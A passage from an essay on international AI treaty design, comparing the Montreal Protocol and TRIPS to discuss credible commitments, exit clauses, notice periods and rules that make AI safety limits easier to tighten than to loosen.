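The ozone problem was also easier in ways that a voting rule can't reproduce. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the treaty's success to clear scientific agreement, the availability of substitutes, and money and technology for developing countries. AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and affects competition more sharply. Officials can measure a chemical in tonnes, but experts still disagree about how to test whether a model is dangerous. Manufacturers could often sell a replacement for CFCs, while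 a laboratory that gives up its most capable model may have nothing as profitable to sell instead.

The Montreal Protocol therefore partly answers the objection about relying on one case. It shows that TRIPS was slow because of its particular procedures, and that governments can write a binding treaty with faster ones, though it cannot establish that they would agree to such procedures for AI.

### Revision and credible commitment

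A commitment is credible when others expect its author to keep it even after it becomes inconvenient. Easy revision weakens that expectation, which is why few people can rely on a company's framework for long. Yet the parties to the Montreal Protocol revised their limits repeatedly without losing one another's trust.

One reason is that no party could revise its own duties alone. The parties also used adjustments mainly to tighten limits, so a country that had invested in substitutes had little fear that others would go back to CFCs. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* also points to regular reporting, with incentives and penalties to encourage compliance. The protocol restricts trade with countries that stay outside it and pays developing countries to help them comply. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without facing similar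 restrictions or losing similar support.

States may still refuse to sign a promise they cannot get out of. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a country loses 4 points by accepting a limit on AI and gains 6 if its rival complies. The country also sees a one-in-five chance that the limit will prove a mistake and lose it 15 points, an expected loss of 3.

- If neither country can leave, it expects 6 − 4 − 3 = −1, and refuses to sign.
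- Suppose an exit clause removes the risk of being trapped but lowers the chance of the rival's compliance to 80 per cent. The country now expects 4.8 − 4 = 0.8, and signs.
- If leaving is so easy that the rival's compliance falls to 60 per cent, it expects 3.6 − 4 = −0.4, and refuses again.

Finke weighs a similar trade-off in designing an agreement between NATO countries and China. A condition for relaxing the limits should accurately reflect whether the risk has fallen, be verifiable by all parties, and leave states enough sovereignty that they are willing to join. These aims conflict. "AI is now safe" is the right condition, but it is hard to verify. Parties could easily verify that five years have passed, but that wouldn't show whether AI is safe. Developers would also have a strong incentive to satisfy the wording of any condition, whether or not the danger had passed.

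None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw earlier on four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest-built frontier data centre so far has taken. With a longer notice period, a country outside the agreement might catch up before a member could respond. But four months is shorter than the WTO's six and would give the remaining members little time to react.

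The lapse of the TRIPS moratorium in March 2026 shows the risk of fixed periods. If an AI limit expires unless the parties renew it, one government can end it by withholding consent, and Finke notes that developers who expect this could prepare to expand as soon as it ends. If the limit instead continues until the parties agree to relax it, one government can keep it in place after the danger has passed. Continuing by default is safer if the main fear is an irreversible catastrophe. But it is also closer to the lock-in that developing countries faced under TRIPS, and could delay useful medicines or other benefits of AI.

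Governments could reduce this conflict by using different procedures for different parts of an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes its purposes hard to change, allows quick changes to technical details and schedules a review at least every three years. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a related design, the framework convention, in which states first agree on general duties and add the specifics later in protocols. The Montreal Protocol grew out of such a convention, signed in 1985.

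Negotiators could also make safety limits easier to tighten than to loosen. Outsiders who fear the technology would gain most from this if changes also required a majority of their own group, as the ozone treaty requires a majority of developing countries. Countries that hope to grow through AI might see the limits as another set of standards that only get stricter, like the patent rules in TRIPS, and ask for money or access to models before agreeing.
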